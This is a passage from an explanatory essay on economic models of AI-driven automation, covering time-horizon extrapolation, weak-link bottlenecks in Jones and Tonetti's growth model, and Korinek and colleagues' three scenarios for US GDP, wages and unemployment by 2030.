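where t is the time since the horizon reached T. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore produces an S-curve in automation. Like a benchmark score, the share flattens near 100% even if AI is improving as fast as ever.

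With b = 1 and D = 6 months, the share rises from 50% to 94% in two years and to 97% in two and a half. Barak got 97% in two years from slightly different assumptions. He supposed that the fraction of tasks longer than T is proportional to 1/T and that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon halves the share left to people, so four doublings cut it from 1/2 to 1/32.

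GPT-5's results imply a slightly slower rise. Its time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.83 and gives a success rate of 91% after two years. At METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same rise would take 14 months.

Tasks in a real industry vary in length, which stretches the curve over a longer period. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI takes 20 months longer to reach a given success rate on a task ten times as long. A ceiling on the horizon would also leave AI permanently unable to do some of the work. If the horizon levelled off at ten times the length of a task, AI would keep failing at about 9% of such tasks (with b = 1).

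Barak calls his assumption about task lengths "very rough and not really justified." He also calls the resulting pace extremely aggressive, because it ignores how long businesses take to adopt new technology. An AI that succeeds at half of all tasks automates half of them only if someone can easily tell its successes from its failures.

This pace would be much faster than past automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that US businesses have automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, Barak's four halvings would take about 160 years instead of two.

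### What the remaining tasks do to output

Suppose that people still do a share u of the work and that AI multiplies what gets done on all other tasks by m. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, output relative to its starting level is

Y = 1/(u + (1 − u)/m)

Barak applies this formula, a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, to productivity in research. Y can't exceed 1/u, however large m becomes. If capability m grows exponentially from 1 and the bottleneck stays fixed, output Y follows exactly the logistic curve from the opening section, with a ceiling of K = 1/u.

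The ceiling rises only if AI takes over more tasks. If the number of research tasks left to humans halved every six months, AI would take over 75% of them each year. If AI also became ten times as productive at its tasks each year, research productivity would rise almost 14-fold in two years. Barak thinks 9% of the remaining tasks a year may be more reasonable than 75%. At that rate, transformative growth takes one to two decades in Jones's fuller model.

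The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, which makes them strong complements. If AI multiplies the labour for half of all tasks and nobody moves between tasks, output doubles when AI labour is unlimited. It reaches 1.998 times its starting level when AI labour stops at 1,000 times its own starting level, so a ceiling that high hardly matters. If workers could move to the tasks AI can't do, output would reach 4 times its starting level without the ceiling and 3.76 times with it.

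The ceiling matters much more if AI multiplies all labour. If labour earns 60% of income and capital is fixed, output is proportional to labour^0.6 under the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, which Barak also uses.

| AI multiplies labour by | Output if this applies to half of tasks | Output if this applies to all labour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 16 | 1.9× | 5.3× |
| 1,000 | 1.998× | 63× |
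| 1 million | 2.0× | 4,000× |
| no limit | 2× | no limit |

If AI labour doubled every six months, it would reach 1,000 times its starting level in five years. If AI labour hit a ceiling at that point, output would stop growing at 63 times its starting level. Without the ceiling, output would continue to more than double every year.

That result depends on how well labour can replace capital. Cobb–Douglas assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed capital, even unlimited labour would raise output only 2.5 times, and a ceiling of 1,000 would again make almost no difference. Fixed capital is a short-run assumption. If capital grew in line with output, a thousandfold increase in labour would eventually raise output a thousandfold under Cobb–Douglas.

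All the finite gains in the table are level effects, which make the economy larger but leave its long-run growth rate unchanged. If output doubled over ten years because of AI, annual growth would be about 7 percentage points higher for that decade and would then return to its old rate. Trammell and Korinek distinguish level effects from a permanent rise in the growth rate, as after the Industrial Revolution, and from growth that keeps accelerating. A few years of fast growth would be compatible with all three.

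### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti built a growth model around such bottlenecks, which they call weak links. Computers are the standard example. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have about 100 million times as much computing power as in the early 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

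In the model, output combines many tasks with an elasticity of substitution, σ, of only 0.3. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. A fixed share of output funds research, which improves machines much faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research.

Before running the full model, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, with everything else unchanged:

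Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%. Automating all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. These figures are very sensitive to the elasticity. The gain from automating cognitive work rises to 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

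They calibrated the full model to US data from 1950 to 2023. Over that period, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33% to 81%, and machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

The automation figures come from ChatGPT, which listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated how many of them machines performed in each decade. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' annual advantage would fall from 3.6 to 0.1 points.

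They then projected growth in two ways. If past trends continue, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

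That version of the paper had growth approaching 10% in the faster case, but Jones's slides for a talk about a month later, in May 2026, showed it reaching 13%.

Jones and Tonetti also modeled three long-run paths for automation. In the first, machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the second, machines take over every task by some finite date, and growth explodes. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If historical trends continue, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so a ceiling on automation greatly affects long-run growth but barely changes forecasts for this century.

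In the third case, the long-run growth rate depends on a measure of feedback, Φ, which has its threshold at 1, like the returns to research effort, r. Below the threshold,

long-run growth = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, 1% a year in the model. If history continues, Φ is 0.95 and growth slowly approaches 19% a year. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9%, and above 1 growth explodes. An approximation in the paper puts Φ at about 1 with an elasticity of 0.3, and the same approximation gives 1.3 with an elasticity of 0.5. The data can't settle which side of the threshold the economy is on, although this would make little difference to growth over the next few decades.

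Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones, and adds that AI can't create land or natural resources and that organisations and politics adapt slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

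The speed of automation seems to be the weakest part of the projections. The human share of tasks halves every six months in Barak's calculation, but about every 41 years at the historical rate. Even at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% a year, halving takes more than sixteen years. Weak links would slow growth for a long time at either historical rate, but only briefly at a pace close to Barak's.

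### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled what different speeds of AI progress would mean for the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. Co-author Anton Korinek heads the company's work on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), and co-author Peter McCrory is also an economist there. Charles Jones, another co-author, is the Jones of the weak-links model. The paper states that its views are the authors' own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but the equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the main inputs in an online tool.

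Each scenario has a path for three quantities. The first is AI's reach, the share of the economy's human tasks that AI affects. The second is diffusion, the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI or hand over to it. Both follow logistic curves, with a ceiling of 62.4% for reach (the share of workers in cognitive occupations) and 100% for diffusion. The third is the productivity gain on each piece of work, which stays constant in the modest scenario and grows exponentially in the others.

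In mid-2026 AI's reach is 14%, based partly on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, and diffusion is 10%. The scenarios then separate:

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

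The elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for other work, and the more extreme scenarios make it harder for them to change occupation. Wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly, closing half the gap to their market level each year. The results for the start of 2030 are as follows:

| Results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
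| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

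Wages rise outside cognitive work because demand grows for the tasks that AI can't do. These tasks are the weak links, and the people who do them become relatively scarce. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the model on each complete set of answers. In the median result, GDP was 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%.

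### Shape, speed and economic assumptions

The shape of the curves explains almost none of the difference between the scenarios, because all three use logistic curves with the same ceilings for reach and diffusion. Korinek and colleagues also set the values for 2026 and 2030 directly, so a different curve could change only the values in between. If reach and diffusion in the extreme scenario grew exponentially to the same 2030 values, more of the increase would come at the end. In a rough calculation that leaves out the slow adjustment of wages and hiring, this raises growth in the final year from about 19% to about 24% but leaves GDP in 2030 unchanged.

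The curve's shape would matter soon after 2030. Continued exponential growth would take both reach and diffusion to their ceilings by the start of 2031, whereas the logistic curves slow down well before that. The paper stops at 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots that could do physical work.

Speed matters far more. To a first approximation, AI raises productivity across the economy by

0.6 × reach × diffusion × gain

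where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is in logarithms. The result is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Reach contributes a factor of 2.5, diffusion 3 and the gain 2.7, so how widely people use AI matters about as much as what it can do. With the extreme scenario's reach and gain but the modest scenario's diffusion, the productivity effect would be only a third as large as in the extreme scenario.

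The extreme scenario is also fast by the standards of the weak-links model. AI takes over about 9% of the remaining human tasks a year, twice the computer industry's historical rate and five times that of US business as a whole. That is close to the pace Barak considered perhaps more reasonable than his own extrapolation, so the scenario is much slower than converting METR's trend directly into automation would imply.

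The economic assumptions have a moderate effect on GDP and a very large one on wages and unemployment. If investors supply little extra capital as its return rises, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9% lower. If they supply unlimited capital at today's return, GDP is 43% higher and the average wage 30% higher. If wages are fully flexible, unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than without AI. If wages are very rigid, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

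The same path for AI's reach, diffusion and productivity gain can therefore leave workers better or worse off. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's path with scarce capital and the extreme scenario's assumptions about automation, new tasks and changing jobs. GDP was 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income fell by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP.

A more basic assumption is that research can't accelerate AI within the model. Higher output pays for more research, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Any effect of AI improving itself has to be included in the chosen path for productivity gains. Korinek also co-wrote the network model, in which research feedback can produce a singularity within six years, so the two papers differ because of what each model includes. Anthropic's *What will our economic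 future look like?* reports that more than one reviewer thought the scenarios might underestimate faster technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

The model could also overstate output. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where mass unemployment could reduce spending and cause further job losses.

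Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. The scenarios' effects on GDP and employment diverge mostly after 2027, and a recession could hide the early differences. Data on AI use should distinguish the scenarios sooner. According to the paper's equations, AI's share of all human tasks rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 1.9% a year later in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. By mid-2028 the shares are 2.6%, 5.3% and 12%.
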